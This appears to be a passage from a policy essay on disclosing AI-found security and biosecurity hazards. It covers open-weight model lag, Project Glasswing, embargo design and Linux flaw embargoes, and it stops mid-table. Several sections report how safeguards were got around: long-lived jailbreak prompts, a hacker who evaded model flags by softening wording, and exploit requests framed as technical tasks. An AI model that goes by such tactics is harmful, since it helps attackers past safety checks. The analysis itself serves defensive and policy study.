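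Attackers care about the cost per success. The Japanese institute's run of GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks would have cost about $679 at list prices. The model gained the ability to run any code in seven attempts, so each success cost about $97. The Chrome attack that Le Fil IA reports cost $20.40. Neither sum would deter anyone who wants to break into a browser for profit, and some attackers pay nothing. The institute notes reports of criminals running open-weight models on hijacked cloud accounts.

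When GLM-5.2 came out, security researchers were already worried that hacking ability was becoming much cheaper and easier to get, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe goes further and argues that no single hard task holds most cybercrime back. Criminals therefore gain more, he says, from a decent model they can run privately and use at every stage of their work than from a brilliant one they can't get. If he is right, total hazard depends less on the most capable model than the debate over Mythos suggests. A finding about what the best model can do would then matter mainly to the few attackers who need that level of skill, such as intelligence agencies, and those attackers are also the most likely to have it already.

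Cheaper models lower a paper's marginal hazard by giving more people the capability without the paper. But if the paper's method still improves results, cheaper models also raise the hazard, because more people can use that method.

### When the hazard rises

A finding can become more hazardous to publish as it ages if the number of people able to use it grows faster than the help it gives each of them shrinks. In an invented example, 100 people could use a method today, and it would raise each one's chance of causing a serious incident by one percentage point, so publishing adds one expected incident. A year later, cheap open models can do most of the job without the method, so it adds only 0.2 points per person, but 2,000 people can now use it and publishing adds four expected incidents. An author who waited the year because the method was "going stale" would be publishing when the expected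 harm was four times as large.

Stronger models can also make an old method more useful. In the Japanese tests, the same three changes of settings added 0.57 points to GLM-5.2's score and 7.73 points to GLM-5.3's. Most of the larger gain came from fixing a fault that had kept GLM-5.3 from submitting its work, and that fix is not a dangerous technique. But someone who had tried the changes only on the older model would have judged them almost worthless. A researcher who finds a way to make a model plan longer attacks, and sees a small effect today, should consider that the effect may be larger on next year's model. Retesting the method on each new release while the finding is still private would show whether the effect is growing or shrinking.

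Publishing early can be better than waiting when a method will become more dangerous as models improve, because defenders get time to prepare while the method still does little harm. A researcher who expects others to find the method anyway has good reason to publish it, or at least tell developers, before stronger models arrive. If others are unlikely to find it, there is a case for keeping the method private and publishing only the general result.

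A finding's hazard can also stay level for a long time because the main obstacle to an attack is unrelated to AI. An attacker may have a model that can do everything asked of it and still lack money, access or physical skill. Publishing even a new way to improve the model's performance then adds little hazard. If the obstacle later disappears, the same publication becomes dangerous without any change in the model.

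### Why the hacking figures don't carry over to biology

In hacking, the code a model writes is the attack itself. ExploitBench can run that code and check what happens, and an attacker can do the same thousands of times on a rented computer. A model can explain a procedure to someone trying to make a biological weapon, but they would still need materials, equipment and the practical skill to make experiments work. Failed attempts in a laboratory also take days or weeks.

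The lag measurements for hacking don't test any of this, and AISI warns against extending its study's findings to other capabilities. In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct or would help anyone in a laboratory.

Similar scores on general science tests don't show that open models have caught up with closed ones in biology. GLM-5.2 scored within two percentage points of Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond, but this shows only that both models can answer difficult multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and physics. If laboratory skill is the main obstacle to causing harm, an open model with excellent textbook knowledge may barely change the danger. A finding that a closed model can coach beginners through practical work could stay hazardous long after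 open models have matched that model on written tests.

Better defences also reduce the hazard of a biological finding much more gradually, because a new vaccine or treatment can take years, while a software company can often ship a patch within weeks. There is no evidence that the "four to seven months" from the hacking studies applies to such a finding, and the possible loss if it doesn't is much larger. To measure the lag properly, evaluators would have to compare how well people perform real but harmless laboratory tasks with help from open models and with help from closed ones. Even that would cover only the part of the obstacle that a model can affect.

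### How long published jailbreaks keep working

Publishing a jailbreak may shorten the time it works, because the developer can then block it. Zou's team expected the strings they published in 2023 to stop working eventually.

Some jailbreak prompts from that period lasted a long time. *"Do Anything Now"* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected prompts that people had shared online. Five of them succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five still worked after more than 240 days online. Its effectiveness may have varied across model versions during those months, and safeguards have improved a great deal since then.

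CAISI's 2026 tests suggest that public jailbreak prompts now transfer poorly between models. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and used whichever worked best. Even then, GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. Some of this protection had limited value because GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits when CAISI presented this as a technical task with no malicious purpose.

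*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a comparison across versions. It reports tests of four families of automated attack on three Anthropic models, including Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. The tests covered 7,826 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Using the same attack families and judges for all three models makes the comparison fairer than most. But software generated the attempts, so the study measures how well each model withstands a type of attack. A family of attacks can keep working long after every published example of it has failed, so the results don't show whether the particular prompt in a finder's paper would still work after an update.

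A replay study would directly measure how fast a finding's hazard ages. Researchers would save a set of prompts on the day of publication and rerun them unchanged on every later version of the model, with enough repetitions to distinguish a fix from chance failures. Running reworded copies as well would show whether the developer had blocked the method or only the original wording. Developers could easily do this with the reports they already hold, and finders could use the results to judge how long a delay is worth requesting.

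A prompt's remaining hazard probably depends more on the weakest current model than on the prompt's age. In the same month, Fasano and colleagues' simple techniques failed on safeguarded Claude models but mostly succeeded on GLM-5.3. The evaluator should therefore retest her prompt on other companies' newest models as well as on the one she reported. People who run downloaded open-weight models are less of a concern, because they can usually remove the refusals and have little need for her prompt.

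## What limited delays have achieved

The open-weight lag limits what a delay can achieve. Within that limit, the benefit depends on how people use the time. Four cases are documented well enough to judge: OpenAI's staged release of the text generator GPT-2, Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, Z.ai's short hold on GLM-5.3, and a Microsoft-led study of DNA screening.

| Delay | Withheld | Length | Who caught up |
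|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The larger versions of the model | 264 days for the largest | Two researchers, after 189 days |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | General access to the model | 140 to 143 days before an open-weight rival | Z.ai, with GLM-5.3 |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | The model's weights | 11 to 14 days | Nobody known |
| DNA screening, 2023–2025 | The finding, then the data behind it | About two years to journal publication | Nobody known |

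### GPT-2: nine months and little to fix

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019 but released only a version with 124 million. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million on 20 August, and the full model on 5 November.

In the meantime, OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to the larger models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the work. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that they could retrain the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's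 text, but warned that this was not accurate enough to rely on alone.

Others replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI withheld its full model for another 75 days, during which anyone could download the Brown copy. OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

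OpenAI watched for misuse throughout and reported "no strong evidence" of any by November. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had not seen them do it. This is mildly reassuring about the smaller models, which were public for months, but it can't show whether withholding the largest one prevented anything. The Cornell survey suggests that the last stage of the delay held back very little, since people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version's.

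The delay also made defensive research harder for anyone outside the partnership. Zellers and colleagues (2019) had found in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that the best detector for their own text generator was the generator itself, which was 92% accurate, compared with 73% for the best alternative. Gokaslan and Cohen used a similar argument to justify publishing. Still, the staged approach had one real strength in that OpenAI could observe what people did with each model before releasing the next. Its main weakness was that no patch could stop fake text from fooling readers, so more time did not bring defenders closer to a fix.

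### Project Glasswing and its patches

Software defenders had plenty to fix when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Instead of releasing the model generally, the company gave it to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. At the launch, Anthropic predicted that similar abilities would soon spread to developers less committed to safety, and called the programme an urgent attempt to use them for defence first. The programme began with launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, plus more than 40 other organisations. About 150 more in over 15 countries joined later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

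The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May, about 50 of them had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

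The total of 10,000 serious flaws may be inflated. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for open-source flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had graded. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. If the partners' figures are similarly inflated, the number of serious flaws would be closer to 6,000, which is still a large number.

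Nobody outside the programme can tell how many of the partners' flaws are now fixed, but Anthropic has published figures for the open-source projects it scanned itself. On 2 November, it listed 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers, of which 629 (12.4%) were known to be patched.

That share understates the benefit. It leaves out the flaws that partners fixed in their own products, such as Mozilla's 271. Some projects patch a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those fixes. Many reports were recent, so maintainers had had little time to respond. Most reports went out without an outside check, so some describe flaws that aren't real and need no patch. Maintainers will also decline to fix some real flaws, for example because the affected code is rarely reachable.

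In other ways, the share makes the results look better than they are. A flaw counts as patched once the project releases a fix, even if few users have installed it. The dashboard covers flaws found by every Claude model since November 2025, including models that anyone could use, so the restriction on Mythos Preview doesn't account for all 629. Some flaws would have come to light anyway, since Garrity found 18 on Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had fixed before the company reported them.

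GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, so a patch released in October came too late to count as part of the head start. Anthropic reported 421 patched flaws in the dashboard's late-August update. Garrity could find only 202 marked as fixed in the accompanying ledger and complained that the company's figures did not add up. Some of the other flaws may have been fixed but not yet disclosed. On either count, the head start produced a few hundred open-source patches, besides whatever the partners did privately.

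Those few hundred are a small part of the nearly 38,000 possible flaws that Claude had flagged by November. Outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the ones they checked. If that rate held for the rest, maintainers had patched fewer than 2% of the real flaws. An attacker who used a similar model on the same code would mostly find unpatched flaws. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a possible flaw broadly enough to include any distinct crash, and many of those would be useless to an attacker. The firms also start with the possible flaws that look most serious.

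### Why so few patches?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called it "weird" that almost nothing had been patched in the May figures and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Maintainers had by then patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6.1%), and a higher share of the serious ones, 75 of 530 (14.2%).

Anthropic's partial answer was that most reports were still well within the 90-day deadline and that publishing details would have exposed users. But it admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, though this early average probably leaves out most of the flaws that take longer to fix.

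The later figures support the overload explanation. Between 22 May and 2 November, the total number of reports grew by 3,491, or about 21 a day, while the number of known patches grew by 532, or about three a day. The real gap was wider, because Anthropic had removed many duplicate reports from its total by then.

Companies fixing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. The comparison is rough, since those flaws may have been easier to fix and nobody had to persuade a volunteer to look at them. But it suggests that patching speed depends more on who owns the code than on whether the finder has the best model.

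### Who was left out, and was it moot?

*Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, from The Next Web, reports a criticism made from the start, that Glasswing's narrow membership gave 40 to 50 large organisations defensive information before everyone else. At first, partners could not share their findings with outside defenders. Anthropic later let them share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, if they followed responsible-disclosure norms. This helped with known flaws, but a small software company still couldn't run the model on its own code.

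Saxe made a broader objection in June, when even defenders had lost access to Mythos. He thought it was a poor choice of model to keep from them because it ran on private servers where staff watched for misuse around the clock. Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after leading US models declined to help.

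The critics are probably right that Anthropic gave access to too few organizations. If maintainers were the bottleneck, letting more outsiders search open-source code would mainly have left them with a longer queue of bug reports. But companies able to repair their own products could have used access to patch them. The difficulty is telling these companies apart from attackers, which is easy for Cisco and much harder for a firm of five people.

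Others thought the restriction was pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave vague instructions and let the models supply much of the skill. The models flagged his requests ten times in total across more than 1,000 sessions, and he got around this by softening his wording. Uren argues that the man could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer.

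That argument is good for ordinary break-ins, which never needed Mythos Preview, but weaker for Anthropic's main worry, a model that could build complete attacks on well-defended software. When Uren wrote in June, no open-weight model was known to match Mythos Preview at this, and GLM-5.3 was still two months away. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made a comparable jump in April, so Anthropic's lead over other closed models was brief, but attackers could not download GPT-5.5 either. By September, Fasano and colleagues were describing the head start in the past tense. The restriction therefore held back some capability for about 140 days, and the stronger criticism is that defenders fixed so little of the software in that time.

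### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai's delay was a tenth as long. The company said it would use the two weeks before releasing GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety tests and strengthen the model's safeguards. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings. The weights may have come out slightly early, since noze's *GLM-5.3* dates them to 25 August rather than the 28th. eWeek reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

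Two weeks is long enough to run a set of tests, cancel the release if they go badly, and warn the maintainers of a few important projects about the worst flaws. Z.ai listed 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. But if a serious flaw takes about two weeks to patch, even a maintainer who got a report on the first day would finish the fix just as the weights came out, leaving users no time to install it.

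The stronger safeguards seem to have achieved little, since Fasano and colleagues easily got past them in September. The safeguards had little chance of lasting anyway, because Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the public weights. By early September, the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads in the past month, three retrained versions and 37 compressed ones. The download count is a poor measure of the number of users, since automated systems download models repeatedly, but copies had clearly spread widely.

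There is no public record of what the selected partners achieved during the hold. The delay had almost no downside and set a useful precedent, and it might have led Z.ai to stop the release if testers had found something alarming. It was too short to give defenders much of a head start.

### If nobody blamed GLM-5.3 for an attack

If attackers got something close to Mythos Preview in late August, we might expect to see the results. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, looked for them in early October and found "little public evidence that much has changed". *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) summarised Lambert's finding by saying that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to the model more than a month after its release. Lambert concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April.

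In August, according to an article on the site traeai, Lambert had called the model's scores "somewhat astounding" and another step towards the spread of very strong hacking ability. But he disputed predictions of catastrophe, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's warning that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

Relying on attribution is difficult because investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used. A company that runs a closed model keeps logs and sometimes catches the attacker. Saxe pointed out in June that an attacker running an open-weight model privately leaves no such logs. Even the Addis Ababa hacker, who used closed models, was exposed because researchers obtained his working files, which included his CV. Many break-ins also take months to discover, so a month is a short time to wait.

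The lack of any serious attack publicly linked to GLM-5.3 is decent evidence that there haven't been many, but almost no evidence that there haven't been a few. As an invented example, suppose a serious attack has a one in ten chance of being publicly linked to the model behind it within the first month. If criminals had carried out five serious attacks with GLM-5.3, there would still be a 59% chance (0.9 to the power of 5) that nobody had linked any of them to it. Someone who began by thinking that five attacks and none were equally likely should now put the chance of none at only 63%. With 50 attacks, the chance that none had been linked to the model would be about 0.5%.

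The missing logs aren't evidence that hidden attacks are happening, either. A collapse of public infrastructure would have been obvious whatever model had caused it, so Lambert is right to count its absence against the most dramatic forecasts. But a quiet September doesn't settle whether Glasswing was worthwhile, because the patches may have worked or the danger may never have been so great. The same question was left open when OpenAI found no misuse of GPT-2.

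Lambert became less sure within weeks. In October, a rush of critical flaws came to light in widely used software, including PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab, and there was a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period. He gave the Binance theft little weight because thieves were robbing such exchanges long before these models existed. The new flaws are also ambiguous evidence, since a flaw that defenders find and fix is a sign that the system is working.

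Lambert also described a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. He argued that a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page. The test is also relevant to the head start, because Mozilla had been one of its most successful users and an open-weight model still found a way into Firefox. But nobody has shown that the flaw existed when Mozilla did its search, and later code may have introduced it.

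A better test than attribution would be to compare the total number of attacks with the trend before August, particularly attacks on the kinds of flaw GLM-5.3 is good at finding. Incident responders could also collect the files attackers leave behind, as happened in the Addis Ababa case, and publish how often an open-weight model appears in them.

### A fix before publication: DNA screening

Defenders made the fullest use of a delay in a case involving the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer's sequence resembles a known toxin or part of a dangerous pathogen. In late 2023, researchers led by Microsoft found that this software could miss AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

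Wittmann and colleagues published the results in *Science* on 2 October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They had tested four screening programs on more than 70,000 designs based on 72 proteins of concern. The programs' performance varied widely, and the weakest missed more than three-quarters of the designs.

The team reported the problem in confidence to the screening providers and government agencies, much as a finder would report a software flaw, and worked with the providers on a fix. The makers of three of the four programs updated them. Afterwards, the programs caught an average of 72% of all the designs, and 97% of those that seemed most likely to work as the original protein does. The 97% figure is more relevant because a design that doesn't work is harmless. But it depends on a computer's estimate of which designs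 would work, and the programs still missed about 3% of those.

About two years passed between the discovery and publication in *Science*, but the fix took less time. The team posted an early version of the paper in December 2024, roughly 14 months after the discovery, and it already described the updated programs. The remaining ten months therefore probably helped peer review and the arrangements for the data more than they helped screening.

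The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, still controls access to the sensitive data and code. Applicants must say who they are and why they want the material, and biosecurity experts review each request. More hazardous material has stricter conditions, and there is a procedure for lifting them if the danger falls. *Science* agreed to publish on these terms, so readers learned that the weakness existed and how well the fix worked, but did not receive designs they could copy.

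No public evidence suggests that anyone exploited the weakness during the delay. This is only partly reassuring, because the protein design tools were freely available throughout and anyone who misused them would have had no reason to announce it. Because of the secrecy, screening companies outside the confidential group had to wait for the information, and scientists who want to check the results now need permission. The fix also does nothing about suppliers that don't screen their orders at all.

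### Time that defenders can use

A delay helps only as far as defenders use it, and the DNA screening team had unusually good conditions for this. A few organisations maintained the screening programs, the team could identify and contact them, and each could change its own program. Once they did, DNA companies using the updated programs were better protected, and their customers did not have to install anything. Glasswing came closest to these conditions at partners such as Mozilla, which owned the code and had staff to repair it.

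For open-source software, more help with repairs would have produced more patches than extra time. Each day, maintainers were patching about three of the flaws Anthropic had reported. At that pace, another month before GLM-5.3 appeared would have added about 100 patches, while doubling the pace from the start would have added about 420 over the 140 days before its release. When Anthropic expanded the programme, it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. If it had provided that help from April, maintainers would have had it for all 140 days.

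## Running an embargo: what to announce, whom to tell and when to end it early

During an embargo, the finder can usually publish part of what she knows while the developer works on a fix. Choosing which part is easier if she splits the finding into pieces and asks how much each would help an attacker.

### What can come out first

For the evaluator's jailbreak, the parts run roughly from least to most hazardous:

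| Part | Who needs it early | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That the jailbreak exists | Anyone tracking how developers respond | Very little, since most models have some |
| Which models it affects | Companies that build on those models | A place to search |
| How severe it is | Users and officials deciding how urgently to act | A reason to search |
| The class of method, in a sentence | Other developers and people who build defences | Much of the idea |
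| The full method | Affected developers, reviewers, replicators | The attack, after some work |
| Prompts, outputs and code | Affected developers, a few reviewers | The attack, ready to use |

She can often publish the first three within days, but the order isn't fixed. With a capability finding, the fact that a model can do something may itself be the hazardous part, because others who learn it will know the attempt is worth making.

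Finders can easily underrate how much it helps others to know the class of method. On 29 April 2026 the security company Theori published Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that lets anyone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. Theori's work led another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, to look for similar flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*. Kim reported a closely related pair, now known as Dirty Frag, by 30 April. The Record's *Dirty Frag* notes that Theori had found more flaws in the same area and was keeping them private. An attacker could have used Theori's published work as Kim did. Before describing a class of flaw, a finder should check whether other flaws in that class remain unfixed.

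Withholding the method makes a result harder to check. If a second team writes its own prompts and gets a lower success rate, nobody can tell without the original prompts whether the model changed, the new prompts are worse, or the original result was wrong. The finder can make checking easier by publishing the model version, the dates, the number of attempts and the scoring rules, none of which helps an attacker much.

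### Announcing that a flaw exists

Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. Each notice gives the vendor, the product, the report date and the disclosure deadline, for example AMD, Radeon, 9 October 2026 and 7 January 2027. Tim Willis, who announced the scheme for the team, promised to withhold technical details, demonstration code and anything else that would materially help someone find the flaw.

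The notices are mainly for companies that build other people's components into their own products. A chip maker may finish a fix long before a phone maker passes it on, a delay that Willis calls the "upstream patch gap". A phone maker that sees the notice knows there is a fix to ask for.

The natural objection is that a notice tells attackers where to look. Google Project Zero replies that all complex software has flaws, so hearing that someone has found one in a particular product does not help an attacker. That is convincing for a single notice but less so for a long list. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero (2026) listed 44 open reports. Of these, 33 concerned Apple products, and 25 of the 33 were in "Image Codecs", the software that reads and writes picture files. Knowing that one component has 25 unfixed flaws is useful to an attacker, and AI models make it cheap to act on. The cheap models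 in HoF-Bench found most of their targets once researchers had told them which files to search. A component's name is a much vaguer hint than a list of files, but Project Zero's reply is weaker now than it was in 2025. Project Zero could use broader product names when reports cluster like this.

The list also weakens part of the original case for the scheme. Willis acknowledged that notices would be a nuisance for vendors that don't supply other companies, but said such vendors accounted for a minority of the team's reports. Apple, which mostly ships its software straight to users, now accounts for three-quarters of the open reports. Willis also hoped to show how long fixes take to reach users' devices, but Project Zero lists the date of arrival as unknown for 46 of the 57 fixed flaws.

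Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but thought that notices with no severity rating could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. Five of the six overdue reports on the list concerned Google's own Pixel phones and Android system, which partly answers this last point.

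The evaluator could publish a similar notice, naming the company, the model, the date of her report and her planned publication date. The notice would give attackers almost no useful information, and it would let the public see if the company was slow to respond. She should read the company's terms first, because some developers' terms, including those of Anthropic's bug bounty, forbid finders from revealing even that a flaw exists.

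### Proving a date with a hash commitment

A finder who waits may lose credit to someone who publishes first. A hash commitment lets her prove later that she had the finding by a certain date, without revealing it now.

It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the fingerprint to the file, or to make a second file that matches. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, which turns the letters "abc" into 128 characters beginning b751850b1a57.

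1. The finder writes up the finding in a file, with her name and the date.
2. She adds a long random string, at least 32 random bytes, to the same file.
3. She computes the file's hash and posts it somewhere public that records the date and that she can't edit afterwards.
4. She keeps exact copies of the file, since even an extra space would break the match.
5. When the embargo ends, she releases the file, and anyone can hash it and compare.

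The random string prevents an attacker from guessing the file's contents and checking each guess against the hash. If the file listed only the affected project, the type of flaw and its severity, then 680 projects, 20 types and 4 levels of severity would give 54,400 possible files. A laptop could hash them all in about a second and find the match. Adding 32 random bytes multiplies the number of possibilities by 2 to the power of 256, a 78-digit number, which makes guessing infeasible. A detailed technical report is harder to guess than a one-line summary, but the random string is easy to add and removes the doubt.

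Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer about a flaw, the entry shows only a hash and a date. After reporting the flaw, Anthropic adds the status, severity ratings and date of discovery. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes. Project Zero names the product at once but leaves out the severity. Withholding the project's name gives attackers less to go on, but it also means that Anthropic's entries can't alert people who depend on the affected software.

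A commitment doesn't prove that the finding is correct. A dishonest finder could also commit to a hundred contradictory claims and later open only the one that turned out to be true. Anthropic makes this harder by leaving withdrawn entries on the ledger, marked as withdrawn. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and says this date can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. An outsider who wants proof of timing should rely on the first date someone else saved a copy of the entry.

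### Sharing the dangerous parts with a few people

Reviewers and developers usually need more detail than the public should have. Schwarz (2025) divided the material for *Unvalidated Trust*, a study of 41 recurring weaknesses in language-model systems, into two sets. The public set contains the protocol, cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary figures. Where a model had produced something close to working attack code, Schwarz replaced the system commands, file paths and similar details with neutral placeholders. The restricted set contains the full transcripts, which Schwarz shares with peer reviewers under confidentiality and with the affected companies.

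Schwarz also offers both groups a cryptographic commitment to the restricted archive. When files are shared privately, a reviewer and a developer could receive different ones without knowing it. If both hash what they received and get the published value, they have the same data.

The evaluator could do the same by removing the prompts and the hazardous output from the public version, then publishing a hash of the complete archive. Next she would send the archive to the affected developers and, through the editor, to the reviewers. Finally, she would state who else may apply for access, who decides, and on what date or condition the restrictions end.

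Schwarz leaves out most of that last step, since nobody outside the two groups gets access automatically, and an independent laboratory that wanted to replicate the work might not be able to get the archive. The companies have an interest in the result and peer reviewers seldom rerun experiments, so giving the archive to one such laboratory before publication would do more for the paper's credibility than giving it to several more reviewers. IBBIS's rules for the DNA-screening data are a better model because outsiders can apply for access.

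### How many people to tell

Each person who joins an embargo may help with the fix but may also leak the finding. If each of *n* recipients leaks with probability *q*, independently of the others, the finding stays secret with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Recipients | *q* = 0.1% | *q* = 1% | *q* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 95.1% | 77.4% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 81.8% | 35.8% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 60.5% | 7.7% |

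If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, five recipients will probably keep it, while fifty have about a 40% chance of a leak. If the 1% is a monthly risk, the chance of a leak among fifty recipients rises to about 78% over three months. A company counts as more than one recipient if thirty of its staff read the report.

The formula gives a rough test for adding another recipient. With five recipients already, a sixth lowers the chance of keeping the secret by about one percentage point. If a leak would lead to 100 break-ins, telling the sixth recipient adds about one expected break-in, so she should be told if her help would prevent more than that. An organisation that ships the software to millions of people easily passes this test, but one that only wants advance notice does not.

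Google Project Zero mostly avoids the problem by telling only the vendor. It declines requests to share reports with other affected organisations and asks vendors not to pass them on unnecessarily. In its experience, wider sharing increases the risk of leaks, slows the release of patches and leads to inconsistent decisions about whom to include. The drawback is that organisations further down the supply chain start late, which its public notices are supposed to help with.

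### How three embargoes ended

The embargo on Spectre and Meltdown, the processor flaws behind Project Zero's longest exception, had to include an unusually large group. Project Zero reported the flaws to chip makers on 1 June 2017, but a full response also required changes to operating systems, browsers and cloud services. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers had to make their changes in public, and outsiders noticed them urgently rewriting a sensitive part of the system. The Register, a technology news site, reported a serious processor flaw on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, six days early. The group had not told US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, which needed to know but learned of the flaws when the public did.

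Several Linux distributions had no patch ready for the Copy Fail flaw when Theori published a working exploit. Most people get Linux and its fixes from a distribution, such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which packages the kernel (the core of the system) with other software. According to Borecraft's *CVE-2026-31431 · "Copy Fail"* (2026), Theori reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, the fix went into the main kernel code on 1 April, and Theori published the exploit on 29 April. Two days later, CISA added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are known to be using.

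The four weeks between fix and exploit were close to the 30 days that Project Zero then allowed after a patch, but nobody seems to have made sure that the distributions used that time. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior kernel developer, explained on a security mailing list that the kernel team gets a flaw fixed as fast as possible and then stops: "We do not do 'announcements' of anything to anyone." The team has worked this way for most of its history since 2005. In a later exchange, a critic blamed Theori for not following the expected process and the kernel team for an opaque process that seemed hostile. Kroah-Hartman asked whom it was hostile to, and suggested it might be only the distributions that don't follow the kernel's stable releases. Theori's Brian Pak and Andrew Wesie discussed what went wrong on the podcast *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways* (Wilson, 2026), the summary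 of which includes the admission that "mistakes were made".

Both sides have a point, but the finder is the one who can prevent a repeat. If the team that writes the fix tells nobody, she has to tell the distributions herself, or ask a coordinator to do it, before publishing an exploit.

Dirty Frag's embargo lasted less than a day. Kim reported its two flaws to the kernel maintainers on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to a public developers' mailing list, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). On 7 May he gave full details to the private list where distributions coordinate. According to his timeline, quoted in the Linux forum thread *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, the embargo would last five days, but he would publish if a third party released the exploit first. A third party released it that same day.

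SiCk (2026), who published one of the exploits, says in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that he built it from the fix for one of the flaws, which was already in public code. Another security researcher had said publicly that the fix looked related to Copy Fail. People on the forum suspected a leak, but SiCk says he had no contact with anyone in the embargo and didn't know its end date. He also apologised to Kim. Sam James (2026), a Gentoo developer, thanked him for correcting the record and said the episode shows how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

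If SiCk's account is right, the leak formula measures the wrong risk for software developed in public. The fix was public before the distributions heard about the flaw, so the secret could have got out even if none of them leaked it. Google Project Zero already treats a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to disclosure, even when nothing marks it as a security fix. On that view, Kim's five days began too late. Distributions need to hear about a flaw before the fix appears in public, or at least on the same day.

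The early release also gave attackers more than the third party had, because Kim published exploits for both flaws, including one that had no patch, while the third party's exploit covered only one. An analyst quoted by Help Net Security said that neither flaw was reliable enough alone, but that together they gave immediate control of most distributions. Kim acted at the distribution maintainers' request and published a workaround that turned off the affected features. He may have been right that the second flaw would not stay hidden for long. Still, the agreement provided only for publishing the exploit, when it could have provided for publishing the workaround first and holding back the exploit for the unpatched flaw for a day or two. Ubuntu and AlmaLinux had released patches by 8 May. Microsoft saw limited attacks that may have used Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

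### When to end an embargo early

Participants should agree at the start on the triggers for early release and on what to release after each one, because they will have little time to negotiate once a trigger occurs.

| Trigger | What to do | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
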